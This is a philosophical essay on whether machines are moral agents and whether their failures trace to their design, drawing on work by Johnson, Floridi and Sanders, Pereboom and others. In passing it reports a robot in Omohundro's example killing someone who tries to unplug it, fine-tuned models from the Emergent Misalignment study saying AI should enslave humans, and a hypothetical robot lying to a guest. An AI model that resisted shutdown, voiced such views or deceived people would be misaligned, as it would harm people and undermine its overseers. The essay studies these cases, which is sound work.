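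The argument about boundaries works better for a vacuum cleaner than for a machine that produces text. A language model can produce roughly anything that someone could write, including good medical advice, bad medical advice and working computer programs. If its makers also let it run the programs it writes, its design excludes very little. That does not refute the claim about design, since its makers chose to give it such a wide range. But an investigator would have to explain why it did one harmful thing out of the enormous number of things it could have done.

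They also consider where a machine's goals come from, using an example from Omohundro, a writer on the risks of AI, in which an imaginary chess-playing robot kills someone who tries to unplug it. They argue that somebody must have given the robot its goal, and that even if another machine did so, the goal always traces back to a human designer's choice. This could mean only that a human choice appears somewhere in the goal's history, which is plausible. It is less plausible if it means that the machine pursues the goal its designer chose, and experiments with trained agents have since shown that a machine can learn a different goal.

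### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the game by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

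The agent was small and simple by present standards, but the experiment remains useful because it is easy to see what went wrong. The objective was sound, since the researchers gave the reward only for the coin. The learning procedure also worked correctly, because it reinforced running to the right, which had earned the reward in every training level. The fault was in the data, because nothing in the training levels distinguished "reach the coin" from "reach the end", and so nothing led the procedure to favour the first.

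The failure therefore traces to the design in the wide sense, and by a fairly strict standard. The researchers tried an obvious alternative, putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels, and the agents missed it less often. Anyone who had noticed that the coin never moved could have foreseen the problem, though people who build a training set don't always notice what all its examples have in common.

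The experiment still counts against the idea that a machine's goal is just the one its designers gave it. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the right. Calling that the designers' goal because it came from their levels would mean using "goal" for something they were not trying to achieve. It is more accurate to say that their choices caused the agent's behaviour, including the part that went against their purpose.

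### Training on bad code

A result from 2025 would have been much harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues started with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and avoid harm. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example was a request for coding help, followed by an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

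The researchers then asked the model about things that had nothing to do with code. They classed about 20 per cent of its answers to a small set of selected questions as misaligned. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

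To find out what had caused the change, the researchers altered the training examples. A model trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did one trained on insecure code when the user had asked for the flaws, for instance for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not explain the result. It apparently mattered that the answers gave the user something harmful he had not asked for, and that training made such answers more likely in general, not only in programming.

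In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect with other narrow sets of harmful examples, including bad medical advice, and in a model with only half a billion adjustable numbers. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been an accident of one model or one set of code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore an affected model's good behaviour.

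In these experiments, the fault again lay mainly in the data and in how fine-tuning spread the effect of a narrow set of examples. Training achieved its ordinary objective of making the model's answers more like those in the examples. The makers could also have avoided the result by using different examples. But Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed by Betley's team before publication found the result highly unexpected. A developer who had caused it by accident in 2024, perhaps by training on careless programmers' work, would have had little reason to check the model's opinions about human beings.

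The alternative now exists and costs little, so a developer who repeated the mistake today would have less of an excuse, though the cause would be the same as before. The two claims about design differ in this way, and the difference matters more often in training than in clockmaking because developers can choose every example in a set without knowing what their combined effect will be.

### A chatbot that learned from strangers

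In both experiments, the researchers chose the training data. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which was meant to learn habits of speech from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

Microsoft attributed Tay's failure to both an outside cause, the attackers, and an internal one, the vulnerability they exploited. In a statement quoted by Miller and colleagues, Peter Lee said on the company's behalf that his team had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and tested Tay under many conditions. He attributed the failure to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", but accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility.

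Miller and colleagues argue that software which learns from the public always has a vulnerability like Tay's, so they don't accept that Tay's was a particular oversight. They think developers of such software should expect it to behave in ways they did not anticipate. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, and somebody usually understands it well enough to trace an error to its source. Software like Tay keeps changing, and its developers, however competent, may not understand it that well. Miller and colleagues conclude that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

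They also describe what Microsoft could have done instead. Its staff could have checked Tay's messages before the public saw them, at least on the first day, so that the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding. Microsoft could also have had the software learn without speaking. Candid, a social media service, used learning software to judge whether users' posts were positive or negative, and withheld the worst ones. A mistake by that software would mainly affect the person whose post it withheld.

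Candid is not a very fair comparison, because a program that sorts messages can't do the job of one that holds conversations. A better comparison is Tay with its messages checked. Checking them would have been slow and expensive for a large service, but a modest precaution for a one-day-old experiment. Johnson and Verdicchio likewise say that Microsoft might have avoided the failure by testing for this behaviour or watching more carefully at the start. The failure therefore traces to the design in the wide sense, which includes the decision to let strangers supply the data, although the wording of a particular insult probably traces to the person who taught it to Tay.

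Johnson and Verdicchio treat the Tay episode as an extreme case of unpredictable results, but point out that Tay learned only new things to write, and not, for example, how to use internet banking. This is true, and it is a good reason to ask, before releasing a learning machine, what it can do, but Tay still insulted people despite that limit.

### Is learned behaviour a new source of action?

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still say that training creates a new source of action. The CoinRun agent ran and jumped competently towards a place that nobody had told it to reach. Nobody had written an instruction to ignore coins, so an investigator would find no such mistake in the code. If a person had behaved like this, we would say that she had misunderstood the game and was pursuing an aim of her own.

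The other reading is that the learned numbers are one more product of the makers' work, like the shape of the wooden roller. An advantage of this reading is that people can test it. Researchers can't usually read the cause of a failure from the numbers, but they can change one choice, train the machine again and see whether the failure goes away. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in training, and Betley and colleagues did it by changing the users' requests. Both found that the failure depended on something the makers had chosen. If the same failure appeared however developers changed the data, objective and procedure, the case for looking beyond the makers' choices would be much stronger.

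That method is limited because retraining a large model is expensive and a developer may have thousands of choices to vary. Some failures might occur only when several of those choices combine. In such a case, an investigator could correctly blame the training and still not know what to fix, much as blaming "the software" would not have identified the fault at Dhahran.

Aristotle's remark about wood that contained the shipbuilder's craft suggests what it would take for learning to count as a new source. Unlike an alarm clock, a machine that goes on learning after its sale contains a small part of the craft that made it, because the procedure that shapes its behaviour is inside it. But the heating controller's routine still moves the switching times towards an objective its makers chose, and it does not evaluate whether the house should be warm when people come home. The CoinRun agent acquired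 a tendency its makers did not intend, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could compare running to the right with another aim and choose between them. Whether that ability is the right standard for agency is a separate question.

So the cause of a learning machine's failure can usually be traced to the first four choices listed for the baking oven (data, objective, procedure and stopping point). The claim about design is harder to apply when people outside the firm do the training. Suppose a lodger who works nights teaches the heating controller to leave the house cold until morning. He moves out in January, a family moves in, and the pipes freeze before the controller has learned their habits. If the makers provided no minimum temperature, the burst pipes trace to their design, because they could have provided one. If they did provide one and the lodger switched it off, the failure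 traces to the design only if he counts as one of the makers, although he only lived there and adjusted the heating.

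## Why would a machine not be an agent in its own right?

If a badly trained waiter spills the soup, we can trace the spill to the restaurant that trained him and still say that he, as an agent, did it. Likewise, the heating controller might be an agent even if all its failures trace to the people who built or taught it. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument are needed to rule this out. They are the claims that a machine acts for itself only if it can set or revise its ends, and that no machine can. Philosophers who agree that machines are not agents give different reasons, some much better than others.

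### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), takes her standard from the philosophy of action. On this standard, behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is an agent with an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which must be an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
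3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers easily meet all of these conditions except the requirement of a mental state. If a computer's signal turns off a life-support machine, a change inside the computer causes an outward event that harms a patient. Even the alarm clock meets the other conditions fairly well, since a stored number makes it ring late and its owner misses her train.

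The argument therefore depends on mental states, which Johnson denies that computers have. She adds that even if we could describe computers as having beliefs and desires, they would lack intendings to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes her as saying that intending to act is "the locus of freedom" and explains how agents with the same beliefs and desires can behave differently. For example, two women might both want the last slice of cake and believe that nobody is watching, yet only one takes it.

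The two women are rather like Alice in two of van Inwagen's replays, so Johnson faces the same worry that the difference between them is luck. Freedom must involve more than chance, but Johnson says she is using the traditional idea of moral agency. She does not try to prove it, and points out that almost all moral theories assume people can choose how to behave.

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon objects that this brings the dispute about free will into the discussion of machines, so that we would first have to settle whether human beings are free. Johnson could reply that she claims only that if people have the freedom morality assumes, computers don't share it. She would still need a reason to think computers lack it, and the one she gives is that they behave from necessity once people have made them and put them to use. This is close to step 1 of the argument and raises the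 same questions about chance and inputs.

Like an icicle, a computer behaves from necessity. But nobody made the icicle for a purpose, whereas a computer's makers built their intentions into the way it works, so Johnson thinks the two differ morally. She calls computers moral entities but not moral agents, and thinks it is a mistake either to treat a computer as an independent agent or to suppose that morality concerns only its users.

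When someone acts with a computer, Johnson wants us to evaluate the designer, the computer and the user together. For the late alarm, this means evaluating the makers' decision to fix the list of dates, the way the clock used the list, and the owner's reliance on the clock. This approach usefully corrects the slogan that a machine only does what it was built to do, which can make it seem that there is nothing in the machine to evaluate.

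### Voluntary action and production

*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) argues that machines do not act voluntarily in Aristotle's sense. For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows what she is doing. The paper argues that a machine meets neither requirement, because it has no will, meaning no desire of its own that could move it to act, and it does not understand the purpose of its activity. Its power and its goal both come from outside. The paper concludes that a machine's operations are closer to involuntary acts, which happen by force or through ignorance.

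The point about power is weak, since people also get their energy from outside. "Force" is not quite the right word either. In the quoted passage, someone who acts under force contributes nothing to what happens, like a sailor whom the wind carries off course, but a heating controller contributes a good deal. The argument therefore depends on the claims about goals and understanding.

Sison and Redín use a cash machine to show why understanding matters. They argue that the machine is merely reliable, though some writers call it "implicitly ethical" because it pays out the right amount, as an honest cashier would. They compare calling it honest with a child's calling a favourite doll good. A cashier might give the right change because she is honest or because her manager is watching. We can't draw that distinction for a cash machine, because it has no reason of its own for giving the money.

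Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between action and production. The purpose of a generous act is partly to be generous, so a gift made for publicity is a worse act even if it buys just as much food. The purpose of making a chair is the chair, and a good chair is equally good whether a person or a machine made it. Sison and Redín hold that everything a machine does is production. A surgeon's bad stitch may show carelessness as well as poor sewing, but a surgical robot's shows only poor sewing.

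Sison and Redín consider a machine an instrumental cause, one that produces its effect only because people made it and put it to use. They imagine someone who ignores the safety advice and sits in the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy motorway. If the car crashes, he is responsible even though he didn't want to crash, because he chose to sit there. If he had sat in the driver's seat and been careful, the crash might be due to errors by the car's designers. They think this would close any responsibility gap, but they don't discuss a crash in which both the driver and the designers took reasonable care.

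They also make a stronger claim, that only living human beings can have free will and understanding, because these depend on a human soul. They accept that nobody can verify the soul by observation. Yet they say earlier that if a machine had consciousness, intentionality and free will, they would not hesitate to recognise it as a moral agent. These claims are hard to reconcile unless such a machine is impossible. A reader who doesn't share their view of the soul can still accept that present machines lack wills, but has little reason to think that machines must always lack them.

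### Floridi and Sanders on agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the assumption that a moral agent needs a mind. They set three conditions for agency:

- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

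The alarm clock meets the first two conditions, because it responds to its buttons and rings without anyone touching it, but its rules never change. The heating controller seems to meet all three. It responds to the front door, switches on by itself at half past five and changes its own switching times.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on the set of features an observer chooses to consider, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. Grodzinsky and colleagues compared two such levels, the user's and the designer's. The heating controller is adaptable at the user's level but not at the designer's, because its learning routine never changes.

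Floridi and Sanders define morality by a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for a heating controller is that a baby's room must never fall below sixteen degrees, a controller that lets the room fall to ten has done evil in this sense, even if it has no concept of a baby. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality", and they think it also makes sense of calling animals and organisations moral agents.

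This view separates morality from responsibility, so the controller can be the source of an evil without deserving blame for it. People could hold it to account in a limited way by recording what it did, and then repair it or stop using it, without settling whether it has a mind. Someone who accepts this view can still agree that the controller is not to blame and that its failure comes from its design.

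Their account is less helpful on whether the action is the machine's own. If agency depends on the chosen level of description, a complicated machine will usually be an agent at one level and not at another. This isn't absurd, since a person isn't an agent either if we describe only her cells, but we need a reason to prefer one level. Johnson argues that any level which leaves out the people who design and use a computer is the wrong one for discussing its moral agency. This seems right when we are asking why the machine failed, because the fault may be in the learning routine that the user can't see.

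### The traffic light and the traffic officer

Johnson and Miller (2008) replied to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. According to Tollon, they compare a traffic light with an officer directing traffic. Both signal when drivers should stop, so they have the same function, but they are not morally the same. Johnson and Miller object to treating them as morally equivalent because that would reduce morality to function.

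They also distinguish scientific models from operational ones. Scientists test a model of the weather against the actual weather, but an operational model only has to achieve a result. Tollon's example is a share-trading program, which should make money but does not have to think like a human trader. Its success is therefore no evidence that it reasons anything like one.

It is easy to agree that a traffic light is not an agent, but harder to say what makes it different from a police officer directing traffic. An officer can let an ambulance through, but so can a traffic light with the right sensor. An officer might also let a friend through, or refuse an order to stop a demonstration. If engineers could copy every such difference in behaviour, Johnson and Miller would have to say that something else still mattered, such as the officer's reasons. Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave such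 things out of their account, so the two sides partly disagree about what the term "moral agent" is for.

Language models have features of both kinds of model. In the first stage of training, developers test a model's predictions against text that people wrote, much as scientists test a weather model against the weather. Later they train it to give useful answers. We might therefore learn more about human reasoning from a language model's success than from a trading program's. But a model that accurately predicts what people write about their intentions doesn't necessarily have intentions itself, just as an accurate model of a storm doesn't produce rain.

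Johnson has also defended a position closer to treating computers as agents. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computers to people who act for others. Tollon explains the idea with a stockbroker, who buys and sells for a client. A trading program now does the same job within limits that people set.

The comparison between a program and a stockbroker holds only until something goes wrong, because the program can take over his job but not his responsibility for mistakes. If a stockbroker misreads an order and buys ten thousand shares instead of one thousand, the client can ask him to explain himself, and his firm can discipline him. If a program makes the same mistake, the client has to complain to the people who made or run the program.

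### Speed bumps as moral factors

*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) reviews the arguments of some philosophers who count even simpler objects as moral agents. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, observed that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same speed limit. Powers and Johnson (2004) compared a speed bump with a pothole. Both slow cars down, but somebody designed the bump to do so, so its effect has a reason as well as a cause. They therefore called the bump an agent, but not the pothole.

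Two years later Johnson denied that computers are moral agents, but this was a smaller change than it looks. According to Brey, the earlier paper already held that artefacts can't act independently of people, and that people, especially designers, are morally responsible for what artefacts do. Powers and Johnson said they used the word "agent" for practical reasons, chiefly to draw attention to how strongly design affects people's lives.

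Brey judges this use of "agent" by whether it brings out something important without hiding something else. Calling a speed bump an agent shows that objects influence how people behave, which he thinks moral theory has largely overlooked. But it hides the fact that a speed bump lacks the features philosophers usually associate with a moral agent. It can't reason about right and wrong, and no one expects it to behave morally or holds it responsible.

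He proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that contributes to a morally important result, whether a person, an object or an organisation. For example, a computer network that gives extra capacity to some users at random is less fair than one that treats everyone equally, though neither network makes any moral decision. The term also fits the alarm clock, because its list of dates affected what happened. Someone ought to change the list, but there is no need to blame the clock.

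Brey expects that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation, but thinks they would probably still lack other features of human agents. Calling such a robot a "moral factor" would be accurate but not very informative, since the term applies equally to a speed bump.

### Degrees of agency

More recent work divides agency into kinds or degrees. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes basic, autonomous and moral agency. A basic agent pursues goals and adapts to its surroundings. The paper's example is a bacterium, which moves towards food and away from harm. An autonomous agent can also reflect on its goals, change them and act on values that are genuinely its own. A moral agent can guide its behaviour by moral requirements and answer for failing to meet them.

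Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency because they work within objectives that people programmed. A self-driving car chooses its route without help, so it has more independence than a remote-controlled toy, but they call this only machine autonomy. However, a bacterium did not choose its goal either, and seeks food because its ancestors survived by doing so. Formosa and colleagues therefore need another difference between bacteria and AI systems, and they offer the fact that a bacterium acts to keep itself alive.

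That difference is real, but it may not last. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger before its battery runs out. One could reply that it does so only because its designers wanted clean floors, not for its own sake. Aristotle draws much the same contrast between the puppet and the lame dog. The contrast is reasonable, but it concerns whose good the behaviour serves rather than how flexible the behaviour is.

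Formosa and colleagues also compare current systems to people raised under severe oppression, because training imposes values on them that they can't critically revise. The comparison is a better reason to deny that these systems are fully autonomous than to deny that they are agents. A woman raised to believe she must always obey her husband may not be fully autonomous, but she is still an agent when she cooks his dinner or hides money from him.

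Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, divides moral agency differently, separating agents that can act wrongly from those that can also be responsible for it. Suppose someone puts a young child in charge of distributing welfare benefits and the child distributes them unfairly. Semler says the child acts wrongly but is not accountable for it, though whoever gave the child the job may be. A machine could in principle also act wrongly without being accountable for it.

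Semler's view resembles Floridi and Sanders's, but she sets a higher standard. In her view, an agent that can act wrongly must be capable of intentional action and have moral concepts, not just respect or break a threshold. To be responsible as well, it must respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. She argues that existing AI systems have neither kind of moral agency, chiefly because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

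Semler doesn't think a moral agent has to be conscious, and Formosa and colleagues also allow for a limited kind of moral agent that isn't conscious. But Sison and Redín think that a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. If Semler is right, showing that a machine has no feelings would not settle whether it is an agent.

### What malfunctions show

Semler uses Dennett's three "stances", or ways of explaining what something does, to decide whether a machine has beliefs and intentions. From the physical stance, people use the laws of nature, as they do for a volcano. From the design stance, they rely on what a thing is for. Semler's example is an alarm clock, which people expect to sound at the set time even if they know nothing about its circuits. From the intentional stance, they assume that something has beliefs and desires and will act on them, as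 when they say a shopper heads for the avocados because she wants to make guacamole.

Dennett recommended the intentional stance for chess computers because a program's moves are much easier to predict if we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. He also noticed that people change stance when a machine malfunctions. If the program moves a rook diagonally, its opponent will probably stop trying to work out its plan and wonder whether the software has a bug or a chip is faulty.

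Explaining a program's failure by its design doesn't show that the program never had any plans. People make the same switch when they explain what other people do. Suppose a man who has had a stroke leaves his peas, which are on the left half of his plate. His wife thinks he no longer likes peas. A doctor then tells her that the stroke has stopped him noticing things on his left. She stops explaining the uneaten peas by what he wants, but she still thinks he wants things. He asks for pudding, and he eats the peas when she turns the plate round.

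The man is an agent even though damage to his brain explains this failure. So explaining a machine's malfunction by its design or physics shows at most that the malfunction was not an act. To show that the machine is not an agent, we also have to consider what it does when it works properly. An alarm clock is not an agent even when it works, because its design explains its punctual rings as well as its late ones.

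Failures that are not malfunctions are a better test of whether a machine is an agent. A man who reads an old timetable and arrives an hour late for his train has a false belief, but there is nothing wrong with his brain. His belief explains many things he would do in other circumstances. If someone tells him about the new timetable, he will set off earlier next time, and he may check the times of other trains too. One could say that the alarm clock with the old list of dates also has a false belief, but telling the clock about the new dates does nothing, and the "belief" explains only why it has the wrong hour.

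Semler similarly thinks we should credit a system with beliefs and desires only if doing so is useful for explaining what it does. Being able to talk this way isn't enough, since we can also say that a volcano wants to erupt. But requiring that there be no other explanation would be too strict, because in principle someone might explain human behaviour entirely by neurons.

She argues that existing AI systems fail this test. The "beliefs" of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, are too hard to change. If someone changed the rules after its training, it would go on making the same illegal moves, however many games it lost. A chatbot's "beliefs" change too easily, since a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot asked to give its final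 answer again may name a different object each time.

Semler also reports experiments by McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models were better at decoding a message if it was a common phrase, and better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Developers trained the models to predict text, which helps to explain both results. But they are weaker evidence against agency than the game of twenty questions, because people are also slower at saying the alphabet backwards, and we attribute that to practice without denying that people have beliefs.

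All this evidence comes from systems that existed when Semler finished her thesis in January 2025. Researchers would have to repeat the tests on newer models, especially models that can keep to a plan through a long task. Her test can have different results for different machines, which is an advantage over arguments meant to cover every machine.

Semler herself points out a problem with relying on usefulness. People once explained storms and eruptions by the intentions of gods, and stopped as they learned more about the weather and the earth. Attributing beliefs to something is often most useful when we don't understand how it works. If usefulness were the whole test, a firm could make its machine seem more like an agent by making it harder to understand.

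### Does following an algorithm rule out agency?

Sison and Redín say that even highly adaptable machines can't be ethical because they can't depart from their algorithm. This is one of the most common reasons people give for denying that a machine is an agent. Whether it is a good reason depends on what would count as departing from an algorithm.

If a clock is programmed to ring at seven but rings at eight because a chip has overheated, it has departed from its algorithm, but nobody would say it had acted freely. Turing would have called this an error of functioning. A machine that departed from its algorithm would only be broken, so an inability to depart from it can't be what stops a machine from being an agent.

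Perhaps the point is that an algorithm fully explains what a machine does and leaves nothing for the machine to contribute. Semler cites Millière and Buckner, who call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but that doesn't mean it can't produce harmony. Similarly, a detailed description of how a machine produces its answers doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Nor does it show that the machine is reasoning, since the same hammers and strings can also produce noise.

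When a machine has learned, "algorithm" can also mean either the training procedure that people wrote or the whole calculation that the trained machine carries out, including numbers that nobody chose. The CoinRun agent followed an algorithm in both senses, but nobody had written an instruction to run past the coin. This example refutes the claim that a machine can only do what someone told it to do. The weaker claim, that some calculation produces whatever the machine does, is true of every computer, so it can't help us decide which of them, if any, are agents.

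Sison and Redín can make a more specific claim, that a machine can choose means but never its end. If true, this would count against the machine's agency, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the machine runs an algorithm. They would have to show that no algorithm could compare ends and give one up for a reason. Their account of human beings makes their case harder because, like Aquinas, they think people have a final end and choose only the lesser ones. A machine with one fixed objective might conceivably revise its lesser goals similarly.

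Unless we say what a machine's algorithm lacks that an agent needs, the claim that the machine "only follows its algorithm" just assumes that it isn't an agent. We can identify what is missing in simple machines, since a programmer can read a heating controller's whole program and confirm that nothing in it compares a warm house with any other goal.

Nobody can read a large language model's billions of numbers in this way, so researchers have to test what it does. They could check whether it keeps the same aim when they reword a request, whether it gives up an aim for a good reason but not for a bad one, and whether it then applies that change to new cases without a reminder. If a model passed, Johnson might still say that it lacked freedom, and Sison and Redín would say that it wasn't alive. But it would have passed while following an algorithm, so following an algorithm would not by itself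 be a reason to deny that it was an agent.

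## If being designed excuses a machine, does it excuse us?

Suppose a machine passed every such test, and even Johnson agreed that it met her conditions for agency. It is a robot at a hotel's front desk that understands promises, weighs reasons and changes its mind when shown that it is wrong. One night it sells a late guest's room to a man who offers more money, then lies to the guest when she arrives. In its defence, it says that its makers made it love money.

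An alarm clock that goes off late needs no excuse, because nobody sensible blames it. The robot does need one, and Hakli and Mäkelä would say that its origin excuses it. If they are right, machines will never be to blame, however capable they become. But the human receptionist on the day shift can offer a similar excuse, that he got his love of money from his father.

### Design as covert manipulation

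In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) defends excusing the robot. He thinks an agent is responsible only if it controls what it does, intends to do it, and knows what harm will follow. He doesn't require consciousness, since people blame companies, which aren't conscious, and excuse young children, who are.

Courtenage's argument concerns control. He imagines that X secretly wants Y to make Z suffer. If X only stands ready to block harmless actions, Y can still choose between ruining Z's reputation and emptying Z's bank account, and she is responsible if she does what she really wants. If X instead alters Y's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything but harming Z, he thinks she is not responsible.

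When someone shapes what people want but leaves them feeling free, Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control." McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, quotes Kane's example of the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its members do whatever they like, without coercion or punishment, but the community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane thinks they lack free will in a deeper sense, because other people created their purposes.

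Courtenage argues that a machine's design permanently excuses it, because its makers want some assurance that it will achieve the goal they set and so have to settle both what it seeks and how it chooses. Rewriting its own program would not change this, because it would decide what to rewrite by the standards of the original design.

A company also has founders who write down its purpose and rules, so this argument seems to excuse companies too. Courtenage exempts them because they consist partly of people, whose wills the founders did not design. If a company pours waste into a river, its directors can come to care about the river and change the policy. He holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and a company's founders never have total control. A machine has users, supervisors and programmers, but it doesn't consist of them, so their free choices are not its own.

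This is a reasonable way to distinguish a company from a machine, but it depends entirely on the directors. Suppose one of them cares about rivers because her mother took her fishing. Courtenage needs to explain why her mother's influence differs from a programmer's, but he mostly assumes that it does.

Courtenage comes closest to an explanation when he discusses weak designs. Suppose a robot's only instruction is to make people happy by being happy itself, and it has to learn how. He concedes that such a general design might leave the robot free enough to be responsible. He compares this with Garnett's view that teachers and others influence everyone but can still leave a person free enough to be responsible for what she does. He does not say where the threshold lies for machines or how to define it.

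The concession weakens his conclusion considerably. If a machine with a loose enough design can be responsible, then other machines are excused because their designs govern them tightly, not simply because they have designers. Courtenage wrote that present designs bind machines tightly to specific goals. That is true of a program that classifies faces, but less clearly true of a language model trained to be helpful in general.

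### The goddess and the neuroscientists

Courtenage's argument relies on the intuition that a manipulated person is not responsible. Philosophers have tested that intuition on imaginary people who have all the capacities of an agent. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes a case by Alfred Mele in which a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. Their world is deterministic, meaning its past and laws of nature allow only one future, so Diana can work out what will follow. The zygote will become Ernie, a man with ideal self-control, who will think the matter over, judge that a certain deed is best, and do it. In a later version, Diana plans everything Ernie ever does.

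Ernie's position is much like the robot's, because somebody made him for a purpose and gave him the character that purpose required. He has all the usual capacities, so his origin is the only excuse he could have.

Derk Pereboom's argument has four cases, in all of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum is not in the grip of an irresistible urge. He endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons, and he is generally able to control himself by moral ones. The cases differ only in what determines his reasoning. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, describes the recent version:

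| Case | What determines Plum's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Button | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes him more selfish |
| Programming | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to be selfish much of the time |
| Training | His home and community trained him strictly to be selfish much of the time |
| Ordinary life | He grew up normally in a deterministic world |

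Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no case differs from the next in a way that could make Plum responsible. For example, it seems irrelevant whether the neuroscientists intervened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He concludes that Plum is not responsible even after an ordinary life, and neither is anyone else whose decisions are determined by earlier causes. Compatibilists, who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism, have to reject some part of this argument.

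Pereboom was writing about people, but his programming case almost describes the hotel robot. Anyone who excuses the robot because its makers programmed its character has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't excuse Plum in the case where he has lived an ordinary life.

### The parity objection

Critics of the robot's excuse make the same point without the neuroscientists. Genes, upbringing and perhaps a creator shaped every human being, and nobody chose any of them. Gudmunsen quotes Behdadi and Munthe's summary of the objection, which is that a condition that excludes machines because they have designers would fail to distinguish them from human beings, the standard example of moral agents.

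Hakli and Mäkelä reply that someone in a deterministic world can be autonomous as long as her choices result from her own authentic goals and values. Gudmunsen thinks this misses the point, because a critic can accept it and still ask why the robot's goals are not authentically its own. The receptionist did not choose his first values either. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to identify a relevant difference between a robot's makers and a person's parents and genes.

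### Designers have intentions

Designers differ from natural selection in having intentions. Gudmunsen discusses Robyn Repko Waller's proposal that someone deserves less blame for an act if another agent effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about. Her proposal gives Ernie at least a partial excuse without excusing everybody.

Waller's condition fits machine failures poorly, because a failure is usually something nobody intended. If the makers wanted an honest receptionist and accidentally trained a greedy one, the condition would not excuse its lie. It would help excuse a robot spy whose makers wanted it to deceive people, but that robot would be working as designed.

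It is also unclear why intention should matter so much. Gudmunsen imagines that Diana foresees, without intending it, that carrying the zygote will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. Diana still seems to have manipulated Mary. According to Buckareff, Pereboom imagines a machine that arose spontaneously, with no designer, and did to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did. Pereboom thinks Plum would still not be responsible.

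Gudmunsen therefore no longer requires an intention, but still requires another agent. On this account, a person is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is its "causal source", Deery and Nahmias's term for, roughly, the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable relation to the act. If a man drives home, the source is normally his own decision, because he would have gone elsewhere if he had decided to. But if a kidnapper would have got him there whatever he decided, the source is the kidnapper.

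Parents are not usually the causal source of what their children do, because they choose to have a child but not how its genes combine. A cult that indoctrinated someone from birth might be the causal source of that person's actions. Gudmunsen thinks designers are usually the causal source of what their machines do, since they would have built a machine differently if they had wanted it to do something else. But Gudmunsen doesn't think design always rules out responsibility. An artificial creature could be responsible if its maker let it evolve, so that evolution rather than the maker was the source of most of its actions. Drawing a robot's desires at random from a list its makers wrote would not be enough to make it responsible.

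This proposal is more careful than Waller's, but it has some strange results. Mele describes Beth, an easygoing philosopher whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires scientists to replace her values with those of Ann, a colleague who loves hard work, and Beth wakes up delighted with her new life. Gudmunsen holds that Beth is not autonomous if scientists did this to her, but is autonomous if a freak electrical field had exactly the same effect. Gudmunsen accepts this result, but most people who feel that Beth has lost something in the first case would probably feel the same in the second.

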